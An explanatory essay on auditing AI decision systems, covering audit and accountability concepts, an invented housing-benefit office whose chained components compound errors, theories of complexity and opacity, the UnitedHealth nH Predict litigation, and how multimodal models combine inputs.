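# Auditing complex AI systems: specialisation, expert systems and accountability

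## What an audit of an AI system is and who depends on it

Public agencies, courts and companies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions, and most of the people who must answer for those decisions cannot inspect the software. A councillor may vote on the budget of a benefits system whose code she cannot read, and a judge may hear an appeal against a refusal that a statistical model helped to produce. Both depend on someone else to examine the system. In an audit, someone independent of a system or organisation examines it against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion others can rely on. Auditing is long established in finance but new in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer products or food supply chains.

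An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes largely from training on data. An AI system is one or more models plus the data sources, other software, people and procedures through which they have effects. An overseer is a person or body with the authority to question, correct or stop the use of a system. Many overseers are non-specialists, meaning that they lack the training to examine a given component, though they may be experts in something else.

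### The parties to an audit

Much of the vocabulary comes from the auditing of public money. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the standard that national audit offices share, describes an audit as objectively gathering and weighing evidence to determine whether information or actual conditions conform to established criteria. An audit involves at least three parties: the auditor, the party responsible for what is being audited, and the intended users of the report, who may be a legislature, an oversight body, a board or the general public. The auditor must consider whether these users can understand the criteria and make the criteria available to them. A statistical threshold that no councillor could interpret would be a poor criterion for a report to a city council, even if the auditor calculated it correctly.

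Under the same standard, the responsible party may measure itself and have the auditor check the result, as a company does with its accounts, or the auditor may do the measuring. Neither way gives absolute assurance, and the auditor should tell users how much confidence a conclusion deserves (its assurance level). The public often expects an audit to guarantee things the auditor did not undertake to establish, such as the absence of fraud. Brundage and colleagues call this difference the "expectations gap", a term from accounting.

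### An invented example: the benefits office

The office, people and figures in this example are invented. A city in the European Union uses six automated components to help decide housing benefit claims. A caseworker signs each decision.

| Component | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Letter reader | Scanned letters and forms | Typed text and figures |
| Call transcriber | Recordings of phone calls | A written transcript |
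| Photo matcher | An identity document and a new photograph | Match or no match |
| Fraud score | Bank records | A number from 0 to 100 |
| Entitlement program | Income, rent, household size | Entitled or not, by if-then rules taken from the regulations |
| Case summariser (a language model, trained on large amounts of text to produce text) | The results of the other five | One page for the caseworker |

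Dora Hale, who cleans offices, writes by hand that her wages have fallen to €310 a month. The letter reader takes the 3 for an 8 and records €810. She then telephones to explain that a deposit of €500 in her account is a loan from her brother. The transcriber writes "alone" instead of "a loan", and her explanation is lost. The photo matcher correctly confirms her identity. The irregular deposit raises her fraud score to 74, and the office treats anything above 70 as high risk. The entitlement program compares €810 with an income limit of €700 and returns "not entitled". The language model writes a summary stating that the claimant earns more than the limit and carries a high risk of fraud. The caseworker could open the scanned letter but reads only the summary and signs the refusal.

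The entitlement program applied the right rule to the figure it received, so an examiner who tested it alone could find it faultless. If the examiner then declared the whole system sound, that would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about a whole from a partial or simplified unit of analysis. The AI system in this office includes the six components, the bank's data, the caseworker and any instructions the office has given about when to open the original documents.

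*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists welfare systems among the uses that count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The Act requires risk management, documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems.

### Evaluation, verification and monitoring

People often call any check on an AI system an "audit". Brundage and colleagues prefer "assessment" as the general word and give the narrower terms separate meanings, which the fraud score can illustrate.

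Evaluation measures or characterises what a system does. For example, an analyst uses the system to score 2,000 old claims with known outcomes and finds that it rated 6% of honest claimants as high risk. This measurement cannot determine whether 6% is acceptable.

Verification establishes whether a specific claim is true. For example, the supplier has told the council that the score does not use a claimant's address, and someone inspects the inputs to check. Verification is only as informative as the claim. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company could truthfully say it had thought about safety before releasing a system, and confirming this would tell people little. They therefore want auditors to hold companies to outside standards as well as to their own statements.

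Monitoring means watching a system in use. Each week the office measures the share of claims that score above 70, and it investigates when the share jumps from 4% to 9% after a software update. Brundage and colleagues say the main purpose of continuous monitoring is to catch changes that might invalidate an earlier audit, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

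An audit can draw on all of this work, but it also requires an independent examiner to compare the results with criteria and sign a conclusion for others to use. If the city's contract allows the score to rate at most 3% of honest claimants as high risk, the auditor can cite the analyst's 6% as evidence and report a breach.

Brundage and colleagues wrote their definitions for companies that build the most advanced AI models, and explicitly exclude organisations that only deploy what others have built. The definitions apply fairly easily to a benefits office, but usage elsewhere is less consistent. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for technical and process audits combined, partly because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive. A purely technical audit of Hale's case could find the misread figure but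 miss that the caseworker never opened the letter. Verma and colleagues also count internal audits, which an organisation's own staff carry out. These can improve a product before release, but outsiders seldom see the results and tend not to regard them as independent. Under the definition above, an internal check is an audit only to the extent that the people doing it are independent of the people whose work they examine.

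Monitoring and auditing are easily confused. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. In the title, the auditors monitor model safety, but in the commitments Stan lists, each company forms an internal team to do this and separately hires an external auditor. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep its promise on time before anyone has reached a conclusion about its models, and until someone does, the public has no audit to rely on.

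### Accountability

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Usually, the actor first tells the forum what it did, the forum then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and finally the forum passes judgement. Consequences range from fines and vetoes to resignation or bad publicity. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition, but Bovens includes them, arguing that their possibility, even if none are imposed, distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment.

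Openness is therefore not enough. If the city published the code of its fraud score, anyone could look at it, but no official would have to answer for it. Bovens treats transparency as something forums need before they can hold anyone to account. Verma and colleagues similarly distinguish transparency from auditability, which is a system's capacity to undergo systematic, independent examination against standards. A system can be auditable without being open to the public, provided that an auditor can see its logs and documentation and trace where its data came from.

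Audits mostly serve the informing stage. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, notes that a forum often needs the actor's cooperation to get detailed information, and presents audits as a way for the forum to learn about what the actor did. The auditor does not usually complete the process. Bovens observes that many audit offices can expose waste and recommend changes but cannot enforce them, leaving parliament to press the minister. In the invented city, the auditor reports and the council, as overseer, decides whether to suspend the fraud score.

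Writers differ on who the actor is. Kun sometimes treats the AI itself as the actor. Lechterman's *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021) describes an argument by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. This argument fits poorly with Bovens's definition, because a language model can produce text in the form of a justification but has no obligation to anyone, and deleting the model does not sanction the officials who bought it. For the benefits office, the actors are the city's officials and the supplier.

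Lechterman adds that the parties need some agreement on who owes an account to whom, for what, and by which standard. He gives the example of the World Bank, which the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane found highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but barely accountable to the people its decisions affect. A benefits office could end up in the same position if it reported to the council on time but didn't give Dora Hale an answer.

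### Who counts as a non-specialist

An expert on one part of such a system can be a layperson about another, so the people around it don't divide neatly into experts and laypeople. A machine-learning engineer is a layperson about benefits law, just as a judge is about neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind components such as the letter reader.

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, studied a task that needs both legal and programming training. They gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked for a program that would question a user and explain how the law applied. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. A correct program had to consider debts from fraud, family support and student loans separately. Two of the fifteen programs did so, one from each type of team,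 and the participants did not notice the errors in what they had built. Several computer scientists took the excerpt to mean that enrolling in a school would wipe out a debt incurred by fraud. The law students generally understood the statute but had little way of knowing whether the code followed it. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. One told a partner who was debugging, "it doesn't seem like you need my help for that".

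These were students with one statute and a short task, so the figures are weak evidence of how often professional software gets the law wrong. How the errors survived is more informative. Each member of a mixed team was competent in half of the work and took the other half on trust, and most of the faults arose where the law student's instructions were turned into code. An auditor with a degree in either computer science or law would face the same difficulty with the city's entitlement program.

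### What a councillor, a judge and an auditor would need to know

Bovens remarks that different forums ask for different information and apply different criteria. Dora Hale's refusal could reach at least two of them.

The councillor sits on the committee that oversees the office, and has to decide whether to keep the system, change it or stop it. She needs to know how many refusals were based on a wrong figure. An audit has to measure this across the whole process, from the claimant's letter to the signed decision, because good results for each component would not show it. She also needs to know which claimants the errors affect, how long a correction takes, what the office and the supplier promised, and which official is accountable for the result. She can leave it to others to understand how the letter reader recognises a handwritten 3.

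The judge has one claim to decide. He needs to see what Hale wrote, which figure the entitlement program used and where the two differed. He needs to know whether the caseworker looked at the letter, what part the fraud score played in the refusal, and whether Hale had a chance to reply to it. He also needs the regulation, to compare with the rule in the program. Evidence that the letter reader gets 99% of figures right would not help him much, because he has to decide whether it got this one right.

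The auditor has to supply material that both can use, and so needs the most evidence. This would include the version of each component running on the day, the scans and recordings, every intermediate result, the contract, the regulations, the office's instructions to its staff and interviews with caseworkers. Some of the evidence lies outside the city. If the case summariser runs on one of the most advanced commercial models, Brundage and colleagues would hold that an audit of the office is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too. The work requires knowledge of handwriting and speech recognition, face matching, statistics, language models and benefits law, and few people know all of these fields. It also depends on what the office has kept. If the city deletes call recordings after thirty days, no auditor can replay the call to establish that Hale said "a loan".

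## Complexity and opacity

An auditor of the city's benefits office would face two difficulties that people often confuse. The system is complex, meaning that its behaviour depends on how its parts affect one another. It is also opaque to many of the people around it, who cannot learn why it produced a given result. Complexity is a property of the system itself, whereas opacity depends on the observer, so a fraud score can be opaque to Dora Hale and clear to the engineer who built it.

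### Complexity without opacity, and opacity without complexity

Size alone does not make a system complex. Suppose a city has a table of ten million rows listing the highest rent it will cover for each address and household size. Nobody could read it all, but a mistake in one row has no effect on the others. An auditor who checks 300 rows at random and finds no mistakes can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rows are wrong, however long the table is. Anyone with access to the table can see why it returned a particular figure.

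A simple formula can be opaque if it is kept secret. Suppose a supplier gives each claimant ten points for every change of address in the past two years and five for every late rent payment, but tells nobody. The sum is easy, but a claimant who gets 35 points cannot find out why. Publishing the formula would remove the opacity without changing the formula itself.

Complexity can also exist without opacity. John Conway's Game of Life runs on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on only if exactly three are. Patterns spread, collide and die out in ways that people usually discover only by running the game. But an observer with a record of the steps can trace back, neighbour by neighbour, why any cell is on or off.

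### Interaction among the parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon described a complex system roughly as one with many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way". Someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily infer what the whole will do. Simon meant this as a practical difficulty and did not claim that the whole contains anything beyond its parts.

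He argued that people can still understand many complex systems because these systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each group of parts and weak, but not zero, between groups. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls and well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost one temperature.

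Simon wrote *r*ᵢⱼ for the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference between them. The rate is large for neighbouring cubicles in the same room, small for cubicles on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. The building is nearly decomposable because every rate between rooms falls below some small limit, ε. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures across the building.

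Whether an auditor can check a system part by part depends on its near-decomposability. Simon used a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, to illustrate the effort this can save. A burglar trying combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve one dial at a time and needs only about 500. Auditing components separately saves effort in the same way, provided that each component's correctness does not depend on what the others are doing. Simon suspected that complex systems without this structure may largely escape human understanding.

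The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that in a non-linear system a small initial difference can produce a large difference in the outcome, which makes it harder to separate one subsystem's influence from another's. The benefits office has two thresholds where this happens. Incomes of €699 and €701 fall on opposite sides of the income limit, and the office treats a score of 71 very differently from a score of 70. A link between two components can therefore be weak on average and still determine the outcome of claims near a threshold.

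The office is only partly decomposable. The photo matcher interacts little with the letter reader, so an auditor could reasonably test them separately. But the case summariser uses the results of all five other components. Simon found a similar case in economics, where consumption is strongly linked to most other parts of the economy, and he had to loosen his account of decomposability to include it.

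Six components make 15 pairs and 20 triples. Only six pairs pass data directly: the summariser with each of the other five components, and the letter reader with the entitlement program. Other pairs interact through the claim. The call transcriber sends nothing to the fraud score, but because it lost Hale's explanation of the deposit, the caseworker had no reason to discount the score of 74. Testing the transcriber and the fraud score on separate samples would not reveal this, because the harm came from both making errors on the same claim.

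If each of the six components exists in three versions, the office's software has 3⁶, or 729, possible configurations. Testing them all would take almost three years, at one working day per test and 250 working days a year.

Errors also accumulate across steps. Suppose a correct decision needs six steps, each step is right 98% of the time, and errors occur independently. The chance that all six are right is 0.98⁶, or about 89%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 114 would contain at least one wrong step, even though every component met a contractual requirement of 98% accuracy. To get 98% of claims right, the office would need each step to be right about 99.7% of the time.

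An auditor should test the assumption that errors are independent. If every component made its errors on the same claims, perhaps because the paperwork was muddled, 98% of claims would be free of errors. If no two errors fell on the same claim, the figure would be 88%. The auditor cannot work out from the component scores where the office falls in this range. A caseworker may also catch some errors, and others may not affect the decision, so the auditor has to follow a sample of claims through the whole process.

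This arithmetic underlies abstraction error, the mistake of judging a whole from one part of it. Brundage and colleagues locate risk in the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices. On their view, an examiner who tested all six components together could still make this mistake by leaving out the office's instructions to its caseworkers. Nor can the examiner judge the parts from the whole. A finding that 11% of claims go wrong does not show which component is faulty, or whether any is.

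### Feedback, change and several suppliers

Interactions are harder to audit when they change, and *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) explains why they often do. Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience as engineers at Google and did not measure how common the problems are. The paper predates today's language models, but the mechanisms it describes arise wherever a model learns from data that someone else controls.

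The central mechanism is known as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model with several inputs learns how much weight to give each one based on all the others. Suppose the fraud score relies on irregular deposits and late rent payments, which often occur together. If banks begin to label loans between relatives, fewer deposits will look irregular. When the supplier retrains the model, it may give late rent more weight, and a claimant whose own records have not changed may get a different score.

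Improving one part of a system can make the whole perform worse. Suppose the bank's data has always overstated deposits by 10%, and the model was trained on those figures. When the bank corrects the data, every score that depends on deposits may shift, even though the model has not changed. Sculley and colleagues also warn that improving one of several models used in combination can make the combined result worse if its remaining errors tend to coincide with those of the other models.

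Feedback arises when a system's results affect the data it later learns from. For example, two districts might each have 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. Because of past scores, the office investigates 400 randomly chosen claims in the northern district and 100 in the southern one, and finds 20 frauds in the north and 5 in the south. If the supplier then trains a new model on the confirmed cases without allowing for where the office looked, the north will seem to have four times as much fraud as the south. The office will then follow the new scores and send still more investigators north.

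Sculley and colleagues consider feedback loops between separate systems harder to find than loops within one system. Two investment firms, for example, may each run a model that predicts share prices. An error in one firm's model changes what that firm buys, which moves the market and so affects the other firm's model. Neither firm could discover this loop by inspecting its own software.

Frequent change and divided ownership make all of this worse. The city might buy its six components from four companies, each of which issues updates on its own schedule. Other departments may also start using a result without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers. If the city's housing department copies the fraud score from a shared file to rank applicants for flats, any change to the score can affect who gets a flat, and an auditor of the benefits office may never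 find out.

Programmers have tools that trace dependencies between pieces of code, but Sculley and colleagues found such tools far less common for data. One precaution is to keep a frozen version of an input until someone has checked the new one, though this means working with older data. Restricting access to a model's results also helps prevent undeclared uses. Old code can also be dangerous. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

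### Why testing before deployment is not enough

A supplier normally tests a model on past data before selling it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only afterwards. A test of one model covers a small part of the chain from data collection to the final decision. Once the system is in use, the people or documents reaching it come to differ from those in the test, users adjust to its results, and someone finds an unplanned use for it. Competition adds to the problem, because companies gain more from a quick release and a good benchmark result than from a slow study of long-term behaviour.

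The letter reader could fail in each of these ways. Its supplier may have tested it on 2,000 typed and handwritten letters, none photographed on a phone. The city might then let claimants send photographs. Caseworkers who have seen the system perform well might also stop opening the originals, which would remove a check the supplier may have relied on. The supplier's test result would still be accurate for the original conditions, but not necessarily for the new ones.

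Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to treat oversight after deployment as a statistical problem, in which they estimate the risk that a system is breaking a stated requirement. For example, the contract allows the fraud score to rate at most 3% of honest claimants as high risk. Suppose the score flags nine out of 200 honest claimants in one week, or 4.5%. If the true rate were exactly 3%, the score would still flag nine or more about 15% of the time, so one week does not establish a breach. The same rate in a larger sample, 90 out of 2,000, would be very unlikely to come from chance alone.

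In practice the office does not know in its first week which claimants are honest. It learns this from investigations and appeals that may take months, and for some claimants it never finds out. The paper is a position paper and does not show that auditors can monitor a whole public service in this way. Its case against relying only on earlier tests is still strong, because it requires only that conditions can change after the test.

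### Three sources of opacity and their remedies

Opacity has several causes, and a remedy for one may not address another. In *How the machine ‘thinks’*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the scale and character of machine learning itself. All three occur in the benefits office.

| Source of opacity | Example | What helps |
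|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The supplier will not reveal which bank records the fraud score uses | Disclosure to the public, or in confidence to an auditor |
| Technical illiteracy | The councillor has the code of the entitlement program but cannot read it | Training, or an expert who can explain it |
| Scale and character of machine learning | An engineer with full access cannot say why the letter reader took a 3 for an 8 | Interpretability research, or a simpler model |

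If the supplier of the letter reader published the millions of numbers inside its model, the model would no longer be secret, but the councillor still would not understand it. A hired expert could explain the entitlement program to her in an afternoon, but could not explain a fraud score that the supplier refuses to show. An auditor who reports that a system is "opaque" should therefore say to whom it is opaque and why.

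The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who studied computer simulation, defined opacity more generally. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to accept its result. It is essentially opaque if the person, given the kind of being they are, cannot know all of this. A process is transparent if the person can break it down into steps that are each acceptable, both alone and in combination with the others.

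Eric Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adapts the idea to decision-makers by asking whether the responsible person can survey the steps from input to output in time to act. A reader objected in the comments that few people understand their refrigerators either. Schliesser replied that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so a shopper's ignorance need not matter if the people responsible for refrigerators can follow how they work. The time available also matters, since a log that an engineer can decode in a month may be good enough for an auditor but is unusable for a caseworker with ten minutes for each claim.

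An earlier post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) adds that people could often follow more of the steps if they thought the result justified the effort. In other cases, the process itself may be the obstacle. The post also notes that people are often opaque to each other in the same sense, and sometimes to themselves. The caseworker who signed Hale's refusal might not be able to say how much the number 74 had influenced her.

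Interpretability research tries to reduce the opacity of machine learning. Researchers look inside a trained model for patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, then alter those patterns to see whether the output changes. This can produce evidence about particular behaviours, but it does not yet give auditors a complete and dependable account of whichever decision by a large model they need to examine. In June 2026 Schliesser wrote that neither users nor engineers could follow the steps behind a language model's output in real time, and that it was far from obvious they could always do so afterwards.

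He compares this with aviation, where investigators use flight recorders and wreckage to work out why an aeroplane crashed, and finds no equivalent recorder for language models. If the city keeps full records, an auditor can establish what the case summariser received and wrote, but not which internal process led it to write that Hale carried a high risk of fraud rather than that she had an unexplained deposit.

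Where the task allows it, using a simpler model avoids the problem. The city could replace the fraud score with a short list of points that a caseworker can add up, and compare the two on the same 2,000 old claims. If the simple version wrongly flags 7% of honest claimants and the trained model 6%, councillors can decide whether being able to give everyone an explanation justifies the extra percentage point. They would also want to compare how much fraud each finds. Nobody has a short list of rules that reads handwriting well, so for that task the city might accept an opaque component and have a person check any figure that would lead to a refusal.

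### Is inscrutability inherent or chosen?

Tshilidzi Marwala concludes in the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026) that opacity is a structural feature of systems built to push the limits of optimisation. He argues that no one can meaningfully translate the reasoning of deep learning models into human terms. From this he infers that regulators, judges and engineers cannot fully explain the resulting decisions, and that a person refused a benefit by such a system has no meaningful way to appeal.

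The first step is plausible for large learned models, at least today, but the inference about appeals is much weaker. Hale can win her appeal with her letter and the record of the figure that the entitlement program used, without knowing how the letter reader recognises digits. Marwala's point applies more strongly to the fraud score. If the office refuses a claim because of the score and nobody can tell the claimant what raised it, she has little to argue against.

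Joshua Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, attacks the idea of inherent opacity more directly. He starts from the premise that people build or adopt every system for some purpose and decide that it is fit for that purpose, so they must have had reasons, good or bad, that others can examine. Outsiders can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how anyone knows that the system meets its goals. People can also measure its inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll concludes that no system is wholly inscrutable, and that where outsiders cannot examine one, the cause is the power of those who control it.

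Kroll's premise about purpose fits an entitlement program better than a general language model, whose developer did not train it to summarise housing claims in this city. But someone at the city decided to use it for that, and the auditor can ask what evidence supported that decision. The assumption that good reasons exist is less secure, because Kroll himself says that poorly documented development is remarkably common. An auditor may find that the city has no evidence, which would be an important finding about the city but would leave the model as hard to understand as before.

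Measuring a system's outputs can reveal a good deal without inspecting its internal workings. Kroll cites COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether an arrested person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that its scores met a different standard of fairness called calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same level of risk in every group. Vadlamani and colleagues note that both claims could be correct for the same data because each side used a different criterion. Inspecting the software would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which kind of fairness the courts should want.

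Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of learned models are generally difficult to understand. He calls the resulting barrier illusory, because designers can choose other methods, run experiments or build systems that support examination. He considers using an inadequate tool malpractice by whoever controls it. His argument shows that adopting an opaque model is a choice, but the model remains opaque once chosen, and for some tasks, such as reading handwriting, the transparent alternatives may be much worse. His comparison with aviation only partly supports his argument, because engineers can guarantee the safety of some very complex machines, but with methods that no one has yet managed to apply to large language models.

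In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone accepts that engineers often cannot say why a particular input produced a particular output, but denies that this makes a system impossible to scrutinise. Engineers can still report what data they used, how they tested the model and how often it is wrong. He sees a range of possible disclosures between publishing everything and publishing nothing. For instance, the public might receive totals and error rates, while an auditor reads the code under a confidentiality agreement.

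Cofone also examines the argument that disclosure lets people cheat. It holds only if people can easily change the factor in question and doing so would not really improve their standing. The secret formula described earlier contains one factor that meets these conditions and one that does not. A claimant could easily stop reporting changes of address without becoming more honest, so publishing that factor carries some risk. But a claimant who starts paying the rent on time has become a more reliable tenant. The risk of cheating does not give the supplier a reason to hide the error rate.

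### The UnitedHealth litigation

Cofone's main example is nH Predict, a tool that the American insurer UnitedHealth Group uses through its subsidiary naviHealth. It is used for older patients who need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital and are covered by Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance scheme. Wendell Potter (2026), a prominent critic of health insurers, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the tool compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

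The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and other plaintiffs sued in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. The surviving claims are contractual and rely on the company's insurance documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions.

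In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies this. It describes nH Predict as a tool that helps patients and staff plan for future care. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve cover, but only a physician may refuse it, after reviewing the individual case. The company accepts that the plaintiffs could obtain evidence about how naviHealth used the tool, but objects that documents about the tool's design and creation are irrelevant and out of proportion to a contract dispute.

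On 9 March the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of what the plaintiffs had asked for, including documents on how the nH Predict tool works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company also had to name the tool's developers and the members of its internal AI Review Board, and to produce the board's documents about the tool. The court did not require the company to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims.

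The order supports Cofone's view that institutions can obtain useful evidence without examining the model's inner workings. Documents about training, targets and supervision can help show whether a physician really made each decision. According to Potter, internal documents showed a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days that the algorithm projected, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. A judge could consider this target without knowing how the algorithm made its projections. If the target applied to each patient, a projection of 20 days would leave less than five hours of leeway.

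The record does not support Cofone's claim that the company resisted because disclosure would have revealed what the system was doing. The court made no finding about the company's motives. The company's main objections concerned relevance and burden, not whether the tool was too complex to explain, and the court accepted some of them. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the company later obtained another 30 days by citing the volume and complexity of records covering nearly a decade. The dispute is therefore good evidence that an institution can keep a system opaque by withholding documents, but it is only weak evidence of how well anyone could understand the model itself.

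The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed refusals, and that about 90% of the refusals they appealed were reversed. Of 100,000 refusals, this would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, and patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so the figures do not establish the widely repeated "90% error rate". They do count against Marwala's claim about appeals, since the few patients who appealed apparently won most of the time without any explanation of the algorithm.

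A Senate investigation found that the company's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Cofone rightly says that a regulator could have noticed such a change without seeing any code. But the company adopted the contractor and the tool together, so the increase alone cannot show which caused it. An investigator would need to know how decisions changed inside naviHealth, which is the kind of evidence the court ordered the company to produce.

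The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not decided whether the company broke its contracts. On 1 September 2026 it allowed the company to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. The plaintiffs' experts can use the design documents to argue about what the tool was for and how staff used it. To show that the tool's predictions were systematically too short for patients like Lokken, they would probably also need the patients' outcomes, and perhaps the data and rules that the court let the company withhold.

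## Information that moves between text, images, sound and records

A modality is a form in which information arrives, such as text, an image, sound, a sensor reading or a database record. Auditors need to distinguish two meanings of "multimodal". A multimodal model is a single model that takes in several modalities and combines them internally, for example to answer a typed question about a video. In a multimodal information flow, letters, calls, photographs and records pass between programs and organisations, and some are converted from one modality to another on the way.

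The city's benefits office has a multimodal flow, but its case summariser handles only text. The city could replace the letter reader, the call transcriber and the summariser with one multimodal model that receives the scan and the recording directly. This would remove the two conversions that spoiled Dora Hale's evidence, but also the typed figure and the transcript, which an auditor can compare with the originals. In their place, the auditor would have only long lists of numbers inside the model.

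### How a multimodal model combines its inputs

*From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) examined models that answer questions about videos with sound. Each model is built around a language model, which works on vectors, or fixed-length lists of numbers. A vision encoder, a neural network for images, turns the video frames into vectors, and a component called a projector adjusts them to the length the language model uses. An audio encoder does the same for the soundtrack. The question also becomes vectors, one for each word or part of a word. The model then arranges all the vectors in a single sequence, with picture and sound from the same moment close together and the question at the end.

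The mixing happens through a calculation called attention, which the model repeats in each of its layers. From every vector it computes a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it compares that position's query with the key of each position *j* up to and including *i*:

*s*ᵢⱼ = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The model takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives weights that add up to 1. It then adds up the values in those proportions. If a word in the question scores 2 against a picture vector and 0 against a sound vector, and there are no other vectors to weigh, the weights are 88% and 12%. After the update, the word's vector carries information from both sources, with no label to show which source each number came from.

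Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested where visual and audio information affects a model's answer. They blocked attention between chosen groups of vectors, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Visual and audio information interacted in the early and middle layers. In the middle layers, this information passed into the question's vectors, and in the late layers it moved from there to the last position, where the model forms its answer. Blocking the direct route from the visual or audio vectors to the last position made little difference.

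Attention weights were a poor guide to what the model had used. In the main model, attention to the video rose sharply at layer 31, but blocking it from there to the final layer left accuracy unchanged at 42.24%. An auditor should therefore be wary of a supplier's attention chart offered as evidence that a model used a photograph. Selvakumar and colleagues (2026) studied models writing captions and concluded that these models combine sight and sound in the deep layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suspect that this result reflects misleading attention weights, but accept that captioning may work differently. Their own experiments covered multiple-choice questions and models with 3 or 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so their findings may not apply to a large commercial model writing case summaries.

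### What each conversion discards

In a multimodal flow, the auditor can often see what passes between the components, but each conversion loses some information. Hale's telephone call shows how much is lost. The sizes here are invented but realistic.

| Stage | What the office holds | What it no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Four minutes of sound, about 1.9 megabytes | Her facial expression, and the high frequencies that telephone lines cut off |
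| Transcript | About 600 words, or 3.5 kilobytes | Tone, pauses, stress, and any other wordings the transcriber considered |
| Summary | One page about the whole claim | Her own words, and the fact that she explained the deposit |
| Decision | "Refused: income above the limit" | Any trace of the call |

The transcript is roughly one five-hundredth of the size of the recording. Most of what is lost is irrelevant to the claim, but the transcriber cannot know which part a judge will need. "A loan" and "alone" sound almost the same, and someone who heard the whole sentence would probably choose correctly, but a reader of the summary would not know that the wording was ambiguous.

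Her letter goes through similar steps, from an image of handwriting to the figure 810 and then to "not entitled". The entitlement program gives that answer for every income above €700, so nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the figure was €810 or €8,100.

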